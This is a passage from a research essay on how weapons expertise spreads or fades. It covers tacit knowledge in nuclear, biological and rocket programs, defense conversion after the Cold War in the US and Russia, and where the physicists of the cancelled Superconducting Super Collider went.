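The British case comes closest to a test of what returning experts can carry. The British veterans of Los Alamos, including Fuchs, wrote a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain from repeating most of the laboratory's work. But none of them had seen every part of the project, and they had left the written records in America. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them. In 1944, planners expected all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it had more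 than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

These dates do not measure tacit knowledge directly, because every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Livermore opened in 1952 with American nuclear material already available and access to Los Alamos's documents, yet its first successful test came only in March 1955. This comparison is also imperfect, because Livermore deliberately tried new designs instead of copying proven ones. Pakistan reportedly had a proven design from China and still took several years to master it. An American official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

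However, the first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all seem to have worked, which would be surprising if the craft were extremely hard to recreate. Three of these four countries also moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States had. The record suggests that documents and a few returning experts shortened the search for a design, but each country still had to build its own workforce.

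### Biological weapons

Living organisms vary and respond to small differences in handling, so biological weapons may depend on tacit knowledge even more than nuclear ones do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that collecting the right information and experts does not guarantee a working weapon. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same name, based on interviews with veterans of the Soviet and American programs. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

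Laboratory workers constantly adjust written procedures and rarely record the changes, so even a complete set of documents leaves things out. Specialists also depend on one another, and a virologist cannot easily take over a biochemist's work. Both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved weapons work between their own sites. The Soviet sites shared a language and a government and had plenty of money, advantages a foreign buyer could not count on. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had a similar setback when its biological work moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, likewise argues that the essential skills lay in the staff's accumulated experience, not in recipes or equipment.

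Organizations can lose such skills even when they stay in one place. In the early 2000s, the United States had trouble resuming production of a foam material for its Trident missile warheads after specialists had retired.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, accepted most of this but pointed out that the book never says what counts as success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans notes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the city. The Soviet army still spent years trying to turn anthrax into a weapon that met its needs. South Africa's program, which the book treats as a failure, did supply poisons for assassinations. The barriers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes are therefore more reassuring about buyers who want a reliable battlefield weapon than about those who only want to kill civilians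 or one particular person.

### German rocket engineers after 1945

The engineers who built Germany's V-2 missile worked for several countries after the Second World War, and the results differed greatly.

The United States took a team of German rocket engineers. Wernher von Braun and many of his senior colleagues surrendered to American troops in 1945, and the US Army brought more than a hundred of the team to Texas, along with tons of documents and enough parts for dozens of missiles. The Army kept them together and moved them to Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950. Their Redstone missile first flew in 1953, and a modified version launched the first American satellite in 1958. Gaining a working organization saved the United States time, but it could probably have built large rockets anyway. It already had a huge aircraft industry and its own rocket engineers, and an American company developed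 the country's first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, largely without von Braun's group.

In October 1946, the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists to its territory, including rocket engineers led by Helmut Gröttrup. The rocket engineers helped Soviet crews launch V-2s in 1947, and a Soviet copy flew the following year. The Soviets then kept most of them on an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, asked them for new designs, and built none of the missiles they proposed. Most went home in the early 1950s. The Soviet Union had experienced rocket engineers of its own, including Sergei Korolev, who needed help to understand the V-2 but could improve on it themselves. Isolation also limited what the Germans could carry away, since they knew little about the newer Soviet missiles when Western intelligence officers questioned them.

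Egypt hired German engineers around 1960, among them Wolfgang Pilz, who had worked on the V-2 and later on French rockets. It test-launched rockets in July 1962 and paraded others through Cairo, but it never developed a reliable guidance system or put the missiles into service. Egypt had money and a few experienced designers, but it lacked the precision industry and large engineering workforce that the other two hosts had. Israeli agents sent the engineers letter bombs, and West Germany drew many of them home with jobs. Most had left by the mid-1960s, so nobody can say what Egypt would have achieved with another ten years of their help.

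### When one expert matters

The German engineers were most useful to countries that could have built missiles without them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge will keep weapons from spreading, because a capable buyer can learn a great deal from one person.

At Los Alamos, for example, physicists struggled with one part of the bomb because their approach was too mathematical, and most of the simple insights that helped them came from conversations with a single British visitor, Geoffrey Taylor. Dennis gives another case from the 1930s, when laboratories struggled to build cyclotrons, an early type of particle accelerator, from published papers. One laboratory in Washington solved the problem by hiring a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory where the machine was invented.

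An expert can also tell a program what not to try. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iran's early centrifuges kept destroying themselves. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians had assembled the machines with bare hands, and that traces of sweat had unbalanced the rotors. Someone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have told them this in a minute. They lost a number of machines and probably several weeks finding it out for themselves.

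A made-up calculation shows why the value of such advice depends on the buyer. Suppose a program has ten possible methods, only one of which works, and needs six months to test each. If it tests them in random order, it will need on average

$$\frac{10+1}{2} \times 6 = 33 \text{ months}.$$

An expert who names the right method cuts the time spent testing methods from 33 months to 6. But if the program also needs eight years to produce its nuclear material, and can test the methods during that time, the expert does not bring the first bomb forward.

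Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a determined state, but will make its program slower, costlier and more prone to early failure. Abdul Qadeer Khan's career shows how much also depends on the recipient's own scientists. Khan learned about centrifuges while working for URENCO, a European enrichment company, and took that knowledge home to Pakistan, which had the scientists to use it. He later promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but it is unclear who in Libya could have operated it.

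Successful programs seem to rely little on hired foreigners. Carrigan found that they almost always use their own citizens, many of whom they first send abroad to study. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American nuclear laboratory. States may have hidden some foreign recruits, but a large foreign workforce would have been hard to hide. The most dangerous buyers are therefore probably states that have enough industry to use an expert's advice but still need it. Iran fit that description in the 1990s, when Danilenko went to work there. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a British newspaper reported in 1995 that Russian specialists had given Iran's biological program a "quantum leap", but the firmer evidence about Iran's recruits shows nothing that dramatic.

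Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the RAND Corporation, criticized the habit of treating the danger as a simple matter of supply and demand, with poor experts selling to rich buyers. They argued that barriers and disincentives had kept the number of actual cases low. But they also added skilled technicians, retirees, and administrative and support staff to the list of people to worry about. Research on tacit knowledge supports including technicians, since many of the problems that delayed later programs arose in workshops. The ISTC's American reviewers, who preferred senior scientists, may have undervalued technicians.

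### What makes knowledge easier to move

Written records help most when the reader is already competent. A 1960 report by the centrifuge engineer Gernot Zippe helped Iraqi scientists decades later, according to Carrigan. The archives of the Soviet biological program could be valuable in the same way. Issues in Science and Technology cites a 1998 report in a Russian magazine that officials had moved the archives from the laboratories into long-term storage. The move protects them from poorly paid laboratory staff, but only if the guards at the storage site are better paid.

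A capable reader can get surprisingly far in designing a bomb from open literature alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s exercise in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources. They produced a credible design, but they did not have to build it.

Copying digital files is easier than recruiting people, which matters even more for AI because the product itself is a file. Companies already sell programs derived from the weapons laboratories' software. Machines can also replace some human skills. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. But equipment does not replace a workforce. Iraq bought advanced machinery from Western companies and searched the scientific literature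 thoroughly, yet by 1991, after about fifteen years, it had neither enough nuclear material nor a finished bomb design. Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981 explains part of the delay, and a shortage of skilled people explains much of the rest.

Teams that move together can bring the shared habits that documents leave out. Those habits made von Braun's group so valuable, and they are why the missile engineers recruited in Miass were more worrying than the same number of strangers from different institutes would have been. Even a team needs suitable equipment and suppliers when it arrives, as the engineers in Egypt discovered.

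In an interview with George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said knowledge was still the main barrier to biological weapons. She argued that even AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. That was true of many earlier tools, but DNA copying went from a specialist skill to a routine one within a few decades. AI has also improved greatly since the interview, so her conclusion should be tested again.

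Israel and the United States took a harsher approach to Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. Both countries bombed nuclear sites, and Israeli strikes reportedly killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argues that killing experts may slow a program but does not erase what they have taught others. After the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in 2020, Iran's parliament ordered more uranium enrichment and fewer inspections unless other countries eased their sanctions. Agahi recommends treating civilian jobs for weapons scientists as part of nonproliferation policy, as the United States did after 1991.

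An expert's next job affects how much weapons knowledge they keep. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a state which wants to give up nuclear weapons for good should let its tacit knowledge and the institutions that support it erode. Work in a nuclear power plant or with industrial explosives keeps some of that knowledge in use. A job in an unrelated field lets it fade, but may waste a specialist's training and pay less, as many of South Africa's bomb builders found.

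## Did defense conversion find new work for Cold War weapons workers?

Most American defense workers who lost their jobs after the Cold War found other work, usually for less pay, and conversion programs helped only a small share of them. In Russia, most arms factories failed to switch to civilian goods, and many looked for foreign arms buyers instead.

Defense conversion means moving military factories, laboratories and workers to civilian production, but people used the term for three different things. A factory can keep its staff and start making civilian goods. Its workers can retrain and take jobs elsewhere. Or the government can do nothing special and let a growing economy absorb them. A converted factory keeps together a team that could return to weapons work, as Avrorin's diamond business would have.

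### Shrinking instead of converting

Private defense-related employment in the United States fell from 3.5 million jobs in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996, according to *A Just Transition* (Powers and Markusen 1999), a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement. More than 900,000 of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. The Los Angeles region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs between 1988 and 1994, or 45 percent of its total.

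Few large contractors tried to replace weapons work with civilian products, and Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, joked that the industry's record at conversion was "unblemished by success". The contractors had spent decades designing complicated weapons and building them in small batches for one customer, who cared more about performance than price. They knew little about marketing or low-cost production. The machinists' union estimated that product cycles lasted decades for weapons and months for commercial competitors.

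The Pentagon also encouraged contractors to merge and stay in the arms business. At a 1993 dinner that executives later called "the Last Supper", the defense secretary and his deputy reportedly told them to reduce capacity and hinted that mergers were the best way to do it. General Dynamics, which builds submarines, cut its workforce by 72 percent between 1989 and 1997, partly by selling divisions, and still got 90 percent of its revenue from defense. Its shares returned about 29 percent a year over that period, compared with 16 percent for the stock market, so its owners had little reason to want conversion.

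Smaller suppliers had fewer choices. *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors* (Vernez, Dardia and colleagues, 1996) found that electronics and materials firms replaced their lost revenue more successfully than machine shops and makers of aircraft parts. Few of the firms had used federal conversion programs. Most had simply downsized, and their managers believed the firms could return to peak production within a few months. If they were right, the cuts had saved money without much reducing the country's ability to build weapons.

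### What the American programs paid for

In March 1993, President Clinton announced a five-year, $19.6 billion conversion initiative, according to GAO's *Defense Conversion* (1994). Powers and Markusen put the actual total at a little over $16.5 billion, about two-thirds of which paid for technology programs. The table shows some of the main items they list.

| Purpose | Spending, 1993–1997 |
|---|---|
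| Technology Reinvestment Project | $1,369 million |
| Other research with both military and civilian uses | $5,110 million |
| Help for people leaving the military and the Pentagon's civilian staff | $3,430 million |
| Aid to affected communities through two federal offices | $707 million |
| Repaying defense companies for the costs of mergers | $179 million, up to September 1996 |
| Retraining laid-off workers from private defense companies | $159 million |

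The government therefore spent more on the costs of mergers than on retraining the people whom private contractors laid off. In 1995, the general federal program for displaced workers spent $5,620 for each participant who found a job. At that price, the retraining money would have placed

$$\frac{159{,}000{,}000}{5{,}620} \approx 28{,}300 \text{ people},$$

or about 2 percent of the 1.4 million jobs lost. Defense workers could also use the general program, but it too reached few of them at first. The Economic Roundtable, a research group in Los Angeles, found in the early 1990s that only 1 to 2 percent of the area's laid-off aerospace workers were retraining.

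The Technology Reinvestment Project, the centerpiece of the initiative, shared the cost of developing technologies with both military and civilian uses. When it first offered $472 million, companies and their partners sent in more than 2,800 proposals seeking $9 billion, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). Clinton had promised that it would help replace defense jobs with skilled civilian ones. But the Pentagon ran the project, and a union leader recalled Pentagon officials making clear that "this isn't about jobs". Unions tried and failed to make job retention a criterion for choosing projects. By 1995, the program was putting more emphasis on military needs, according to GAO's *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995). Powers and Markusen cite an estimate that only a fifth of its money went to civilian technology.

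SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits* reports that a later Defense Department study of 112 of the project's 133 technology developments found benefits. But the department was judging its own program, and a technology can be useful to the military without employing anyone who has lost a job. Many of the technologies needed years of development, so most of the early jobs were in research rather than production.

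Local projects came closer to what the public meant by conversion. One on Long Island, New York, helped 12 firms find civilian markets and reported 243 new jobs and 458 saved. Even if the project was responsible for all 701, they equal only 3.5 percent of the 20,000 defense jobs that Long Island lost between 1988 and 1993. In Burbank, California, a machinists' union local won a grant to train aerospace workers for jobs at electric vehicle companies. The workers' skills matched well, but the project faltered because too few people were buying electric vehicles.

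Workers who retrained faced the same shortage of suitable jobs. Courses usually lasted 9 to 12 weeks and basic unemployment benefits only 26 weeks, so few people could afford to prepare for an equally skilled occupation. General Dynamics' Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut cut its production workforce from more than 8,000 to fewer than 2,000, and a nearby casino was the largest employer of those laid off.

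### Who found work, and at what pay

Powers and Markusen collected four surveys of laid-off defense workers.

| Workers | Found new work | Typical fall in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys, New Jersey | 27% after a year | 46% |
| McDonnell Douglas, St. Louis | 45% after a year | 44% |
| About 5,000 workers in New England | 49% after 18 months | 20–40% |
| Union members at Lockheed Martin in Georgia and Boeing in Seattle | 65% | 20% |

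These are poor results, but the surveys did not follow comparable workers from other industries. The New England figures come from a 1995 study for the Boston Fed by Yolanda Kodrzycki, who notes that the defense cuts coincided with the region's worst recession since the 1930s. Civilian workers who lost their jobs there at the same time probably struggled too.

RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* (1996), by Robert Schoeni and colleagues, used California's administrative records to test the common belief that aerospace workers had suffered more than workers in similar industries. Some aerospace workers had suffered badly, but as a group they fared about the same as other workers who made durable goods, such as cars and machinery. Schoeni and Dardia published the result in a journal in 1998, in *Special Government Assistance to Defense-Dependent Industry Workers*.

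Displaced workers usually suffered a lasting loss of income. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, Schoeni and Dardia (1997) tracked 833,004 California workers from all kinds of industries between 1989 and 1994. Those who lost their jobs in downsizings earned 17 to 25 percent less in the long run.

A UCLA study of aerospace workers laid off in 1989 points to losses of a similar size. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry*, half of them were jobless or had left California two years later. About a third had new jobs that paid 33 percent less, and 17 percent had found aerospace jobs at close to their old pay. The average loss among those with new jobs in California was therefore roughly

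$$\frac{33 \times 33\% + 17 \times 0\%}{33 + 17} \approx 22\%.$$

The outcomes for the half who were jobless or gone are hard to interpret, because that group would include both an engineer who took a better job in Seattle and one who never worked again.

Highly skilled workers also struggled to find new jobs. In the UCLA study, 41 percent of the engineers spent at least 27 weeks unemployed, nearly the same share as among workers over 55. *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (Thomas and Ong, 2002) also found long unemployment and lower pay among the state's aerospace engineers. Their skills were valuable, but often to only a few employers, all of which were cutting staff at the same time. The weapons scientists who worry governments most probably face the same problem more severely, and averages for hundreds of thousands of workers are a poor guide to their prospects.

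### New missions for the weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories tried to convert without shrinking much. Livermore's budget fell by about 12 percent after the Cold War, but in 1995 it still had about 7,300 staff and an annual budget of $860 million, according to Physics Today's *Tarter Takes Charge of Livermore in Uncertain Times* (1995). The lab had projects in environmental cleanup, fusion energy and space, and advertised for a deputy director who knew about "global ecology and biosciences" as well as security.

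An outside review had recommended moving some of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos. Livermore's new director, Bruce Tarter, responded partly by overhauling the laboratory's business practices. He also spent much of his time with officials in the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House, and with members of Congress and their staffs. The civilian projects widened the laboratory's support but did not replace its main purpose. Its future depended far more on the new federal program to maintain warheads without test explosions.

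### Conversion by decree in Russia

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and draw up plans for conversion. Soviet arms factories already made nearly all the country's television sets and many of its refrigerators. The government planned to raise the civilian share of their output from about 40 percent to 60 percent by 1995, and ministries told each factory what to produce. They ordered aircraft and missile plants to make food-processing machinery, whether or not the plants had suitable equipment or knew what customers needed.

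In 1992 Russia cut its weapons purchases by about two-thirds and freed most prices. Factories needed money for new machinery just as inflation was destroying their savings and those of their customers. Families who could still afford a television often preferred an imported one. When an American contractor failed at conversion, the workers it laid off could at least look for jobs in a working economy, but a Russian arms factory was often the only large employer in its town. Many directors kept their workers on the books, unpaid or on short hours, and waited for military orders to return.

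In 1998 the government promised to invest $500 million in converting the nuclear weapons complex and another $500 million in restructuring it, but it could not afford this and delivered less than $200 million in all. A smaller program that began in 2002 provided less than $2 million a year and ended in 2006. The American Nuclear Cities Initiative was meant to fill part of this funding gap.

Instead of converting, factories could sell the weapons they already made to foreign governments. Mikhail Malei, Yeltsin's adviser on conversion, argued that Russia should use arms exports to fund conversion at home. In practice, the exports often replaced conversion. Orders from China and India kept two of the main Sukhoi fighter factories running during years when the Russian air force bought almost nothing.

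The nuclear ministry also needed customers. In 1995 it agreed to complete a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr, a contract worth about $800 million. Its minister, Viktor Mikhailov, also discussed selling Iran a centrifuge plant, but Yeltsin dropped that plan after American protests. The plant could have helped Iran more than any of the experts it was trying to recruit, and grants to individual scientists did nothing to reduce the risk of such a sale.

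### Growth or planning

The Congressional Budget Office's *Reemploying Defense Workers* (1993) projected that all defense-related employment, including the armed forces, would fall from about 5.5 million in 1992 to 4.1 million in 1998. It concluded that strong economic growth was the best solution, and the job figures support this. The expected loss was about 230,000 jobs a year, while the American economy added more than two million a year in the middle of the decade, far more than any conversion program did.

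In their 1992 book *Dismantling the Cold War Economy*, Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken argued for government planning to redirect military research and purchasing toward civilian needs such as clean energy and public transport. Powers and Markusen add that the government had previously created civilian industries by buying their products. Airmail contracts supported early aircraft makers, and the Pentagon was a key early customer for semiconductors. On this view, the conversion programs of the 1990s failed because they paid for research and training but created no demand.

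The Burbank project fits that explanation. But the government never tried planning on the scale that supporters of planning wanted. Less than half of the annual savings from cuts in military research went to civilian research, and most of the wider "peace dividend" went to reducing the deficit. Nobody knows whether a larger effort would have worked, but even with a guaranteed buyer, the contractors would still have been weak at low-cost production.

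Schoeni and Dardia took their finding as a reason to doubt that defense workers needed special help. Powers and Markusen accepted that outcomes were similar but concluded that all displaced manufacturing workers needed more help. They disagreed about what a government owes people who lose their jobs, which the evidence can't settle. The evidence does show that growth was much better at providing jobs than at restoring pay.

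### Did the promise of conversion weaken resistance?

There is little sign that the promise of conversion made the American defense cuts easier to pass. Weapons spending peaked in 1987, and jobs had been disappearing for years before Clinton announced his conversion initiative. The federal deficit and the collapse of the Soviet threat explain the cuts better.

The promise did help pass the conversion programs themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* reports that high hopes for the Technology Reinvestment Project won it rapid approval in Congress. Members later cut its budget because they thought it was not military enough, although more than 80 percent of its projects had a strong defense focus. Despite the conversion budget, Pentagon officials, contractors, members of Congress and some unions also lobbied successfully against deeper military cuts.

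Defense conversion may have softened some workers' opposition to weapons cuts. Defense unions had traditionally fought to keep weapons from being canceled and distrusted plans to move money out of the industry. In the early 1990s, with layoffs already under way, several joined peace groups in calling for civilian investment. Some of these alliances broke up, partly because the savings from defense cuts went to reducing the deficit instead. If workers were then asked to accept more cuts in exchange for new jobs, they would have had good reason to ask for the jobs first.

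Congress found a more effective way to close military bases. From 1988 an independent commission drew up a single list, which took effect unless Congress rejected all of it, so no member had to vote to close a particular base. Many towns expected disaster, but *The Effects of Military Base Closures on Local Communities* (Dardia, McCarthy and colleagues, 1996) found that the damage in California was milder than predicted and fairly localized. These findings might have reassured other towns, but they were published a year after the decade's last round of closures.

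## Where did the physicists go when the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled?

By one estimate, about half of the laboratory's physicists had found work outside physics within a year of the cancellation. Others moved to universities or other laboratories. Few of the many young physicists who went to Wall Street in those years seem to have come from the collider's staff, and banks had been hiring physicists since the 1980s.

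The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was a particle accelerator under construction near Waxahachie, Texas. Its magnets would have steered two proton beams around a 54-mile tunnel and into each other. Physicists hoped the collisions would reveal the Higgs boson, a particle their theory relied on to explain why other particles have mass. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987, when its estimated cost was $4.4 billion. By the autumn of 1993, the estimate had risen to about $11 billion. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

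### Why its supporters could not save it

The House of Representatives turned against the collider as the cost estimate rose, and the Senate rescued it twice. The table uses figures from *Good-bye to the SSC*, by the historian Daniel Kevles, and from the physicist Michael Riordan (2016), who co-wrote a history of the project.

| Vote | For the collider | Against | Estimated cost at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
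| House, 1989 | 331 | 92 | $5.9 billion |
| House, June 1992 | 181 | 232 | $8.2 billion |
| House, June 1993 | 150 | 280 | About $11 billion |
| Senate, September 1993 | 57 | 42 | About $11 billion |
| House, 19 October 1993 | 143 | 282 | About $11 billion |

The 264 to 159 vote that many accounts give as the final one was a procedural vote earlier the same day. *Back to the Precipice* (American Institute of Physics, 1993) explains that an Indiana supporter of the collider had tried to prevent a direct vote on it and lost. The House then told its negotiators to end the project, and Congress cancelled it two days later.

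The collider had powerful supporters. Senator J. Bennett Johnston chaired the subcommittee that handled its budget, and General Dynamics was equipping a factory in his state, Louisiana, to make the magnets. Contractors organized a lobbying group, and the laboratory boasted of some 20,000 orders worth nearly $800 million in 46 states. But the orders averaged only about $40,000, too little to matter to most members of Congress. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, said the supporters came from "Texas, Texas, Texas, Texas, and Louisiana, and maybe someone from California." Five states had received the vast majority of the procurement money, and Texas had the largest share.

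The same Congress funded the space station, which had many of the same problems. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) attributes the difference partly to the station supporting far more jobs in far more places. A spokesman for the collider conceded that it was big enough for budget cutters to notice but too small for its jobs to protect it. Texas had also lost its strongest advocates in Washington: Jim Wright in the House, Lloyd Bentsen in the Senate and George Bush in the White House. President Clinton wrote letters supporting the project but did not phone undecided members.

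Physicists were divided over the collider. Those who study solids and liquids had long resented the money that went to particle physics, and after a 1990 law capped federal spending, more money for one field meant less for others. Several of them, including the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, criticized the collider before Congress. Many particle physicists disliked lobbying for their own science, and Johnston reportedly felt that too few had joined the fight. Some did lobby hard, including Steven Weinberg, another Nobel laureate, who visited dozens of legislators. *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, a 1994 Harvard Crimson article by Hsu, reports that a Harvard physicist spoke to her congressman and found him more concerned about an elderly constituent's pension check.

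Johnston blamed the 113 new members of the House, who had come to Washington to cut spending and voted against the collider by almost three to one. But returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111. If the newcomers had voted in the same proportion, the number against would have been about

$$200 + \frac{200}{311} \times 113 \approx 273,$$

and the collider would still have lost by more than 120 votes.

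Kevles thinks it mattered more that the collider did nothing for national security. During the Cold War, Congress had paid for particle accelerators partly because nuclear physics had led to the atomic bomb. By 1993 that reason no longer applied, and the General Accounting Office had reported that the collider had no direct bearing on security. The space station's survival suggests that widespread jobs can make up for a lack of military value, but the collider didn't offer those either.

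The collider's supporters had persuaded many House members that the science was good. In the summer of 1993, *Science* magazine polled members who had changed sides since the previous year. Most still approved of the project but had voted against it to reduce the deficit, according to *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*.

### What became of the staff

Congress provided $640 million to close the project, the same amount the rejected bill would have given it for the year. The laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people before Christmas. It had employed 2,250 people in October, and managers expected 963 to remain by the end of March, according to *Super Collider closing forces scientists to discover new jobs in private sector* (1994), an Associated Press report in The Battalion. The personnel director expected even fewer to remain by then because resignations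 were rising.

People with computing skills seem to have found work most easily. Before the first official layoffs, Dave Lambert, a computer scientist, had started a job at Schlumberger, an oil services company. He had worked there before joining the collider, which presumably helped. John McGill, an accelerator physicist, stayed on to shut down the laboratory's computers, and employers called him because of what he had learned about networks. An engineer named Baldauf started his own firm in 1994, which he credited to his experience on large projects such as the collider, according to UConn Today's *Texas Prairie Hides Remnants of Supercollider*.

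The physicists had more mixed fortunes. The director of Fermilab, the main American particle physics laboratory, said he would hire 18 of the collider's 150 high-energy physicists. Fred Gilman, a senior manager who was among the last to leave, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. George Yost had led one of the two big detector projects and then helped run the library until his job ended in April 1995. He taught himself a programming language and hoped to live on contract work until he found a job in physics.

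In August 1995 Physics Today reported that the last of the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates had left in mid-June, 20 months after the cancellation. It also cited an estimate from Science, published on 28 October 1994, that about half had found work outside physics, which would be about 95 people. The estimate is rough and predates the last departure by eight months, so the final share may have been different.

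These 190 physicists made up only about 8 percent of the staff. Little is known about how the engineers, technicians and office workers fared, or about anyone's pay in their next job, so the outcomes are hard to compare with those of defense workers who were losing their jobs at the same time.

Many others had worked on the collider from universities and were never on its payroll. At Harvard, most of the professors involved had other projects to return to, but the university laid off two engineers. Most of its graduate students had not worked on the collider and were more worried about the shortage of physics jobs.

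### Did the cancellation send physicists to Wall Street?

According to a popular story, the cancellation pushed physicists into finance, where they designed the complicated products that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. The Week's *Editor's Letter* and a book review in The Independent both give versions of the first part, the move into finance. The physicist Geoff Penington told the whole story in a tweet quoted in *Defund physics at your peril*, an online discussion. He compared the collider's $8 billion cost with the cost of the crisis, which he put at about $20 trillion.

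*The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Blyth, 2013), a firsthand account, describes two Harvard roommates who were finishing doctorates in theoretical physics when Congress cancelled the project. They saw the academic job market collapsing and went to work for an investment bank, which Blyth identifies in *Physics versus finance* as Goldman Sachs. Their example drew Blyth to Wall Street too. He calls the scientists and mathematicians who made this move in the early 1990s the "SSC generation", and argues that they came to trust their mathematical models too much. But he says a direct causal link between the cancellation and the financial crisis is hard to prove.

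Blyth's roommates were students, so the collider had not laid them off. Physics Today's example of a collider physicist who moved into finance, Jim Dunlea, is also atypical. He had worked on a detector, but the University of Rochester paid his salary. After the cancellation he joined a consulting firm whose president had been a physicist, and from February 1994 he worked at Fidelity Investments in Boston. The consulting firm specialized in information systems, so he may have had little to do with designing financial products.

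Banks had also started hiring physicists well before 1993. Emanuel Derman's *Computing Value* (2006) dates the first small groups of former physicists on Wall Street to about the mid-1980s. Albert Zisook, a physicist working on radar and other defense electronics, joined an options trading firm in Chicago soon after the stock market crash of 1987. The firm already employed many scientists and engineers from MIT. "There are a thousand guys like me out there," he said in Physics Today's *The Physics of High Finance* (1994), eight months after the cancellation. Zisook was speaking loosely, but so many people could hardly have arrived in that time.

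Nobody seems to have counted the physicists entering finance each year, so nobody can show that the number jumped after 1993. The available evidence is patchy:

| Source | Whom it covers | What it says about finance |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis (1993), in *Initial Employment of Physics Doctorate Recipients* | New American PhDs, class of 1992 | A few theorists had joined investment companies |
| Pimbley, in *Physicists in Finance* | All physicists with PhDs working in finance, about 1996 | Between 100 and 1,000, by his own guess |
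| Czujko, in *Status Report on Physics* | New American PhDs, classes of 1996 and 1997 | One of the main kinds of industrial work outside physics, with no separate count |
| Physics World's *City risk pays off for physicists* (1998) | Seven students who began particle physics PhDs at Imperial College London in 1992 | Three were working in finance by 1998 |

More physicists probably moved into finance during the 1990s, but this also happened in Britain, which had not cancelled a collider. Pimbley, who had made the move himself, observed that most physicists in finance had come straight from graduate school or a postdoctoral position (a temporary research job for people with new doctorates), and that few had left established jobs in physics.

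A generous guess shows how little the laboratory's own staff could have contributed. Suppose that a quarter of the physicists who left the field went into finance. Then

$$190 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 24 \text{ people}.$$

That is between 2 and 24 percent of the physicists in finance, depending on which end of Pimbley's range is right.

The cancellation could still have discouraged students, but jobs in physics were already scarce. *The Physics Job Market* (Kirby and Czujko, 2001) attributes the scarcity to a recession, uncertainty at the national laboratories after the Cold War, and the arrival of distinguished Russian physicists looking for work. Around 1994, some university departments received 500 or more applications for a single post. American universities awarded 1,346 physics doctorates in 1991–92, seven times the number of physicists with doctorates at the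 collider laboratory. The loss was more serious within particle physics, which made up only about a tenth of American physics. If the field also produced about a tenth of new doctorates, the laboratory had employed more physicists than the field trained in a year.

Pay also drew physicists to finance. In 1992, Americans in their first postdoctoral job typically earned about $32,000. Pimbley wrote a few years later that a young physicist who started in finance at $60,000 would generally earn $100,000 within two years. Banks would probably have attracted many physicists at these salaries even if Congress had not cancelled the collider.

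The cancellation probably led some young particle physicists to leave for Wall Street a little sooner, or led a few to leave who would otherwise have stayed in physics. There is no good evidence that it helped cause the financial crisis. Banks were also hiring mathematicians and engineers, who could have built similar models.

### A safe dispersal that broke up the team

No government feared that the collider's staff would sell their knowledge to a hostile state. Steering protons around a 54-mile ring does not help anyone build a bomb, and particle physicists publish most of what they learn. Some of the staff had worked on weapons before. Candy and Will Robinson, for example, were engineers who had each spent more than 12 years at Livermore before leaving nuclear testing for what they saw as a peacetime project. They expected their skills to get them new jobs.

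The collider had no military value, which made it easier to cancel and its staff safer to let go. A government that closes a weapons program may face a stronger lobby for keeping it, and the people it dismisses may have more dangerous knowledge.

The staff's general skills were useful to oil companies, banks and software firms, but none of those employers needed a team that could build a giant collider. A National Research Council committee warned Texas that the team would soon be gone. It advised keeping perhaps 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers at the site, for $20 million to $30 million a year, until someone found a use for the equipment. It thought there were only a few months to act because some of the best people were already leaving.

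The Department of Energy reviewed nine proposals for reusing the collider site in 1994 but had no money for them. In May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay the running costs of a cancer treatment center planned there and ordered the sale of the state's property. The department gave about $2 million worth of furniture, office equipment and portable buildings to a program for Texas schools. Congress could have restarted the collider fairly easily in November 1993, but by the summer of 1995 restarting it would have required recruiting a new staff.

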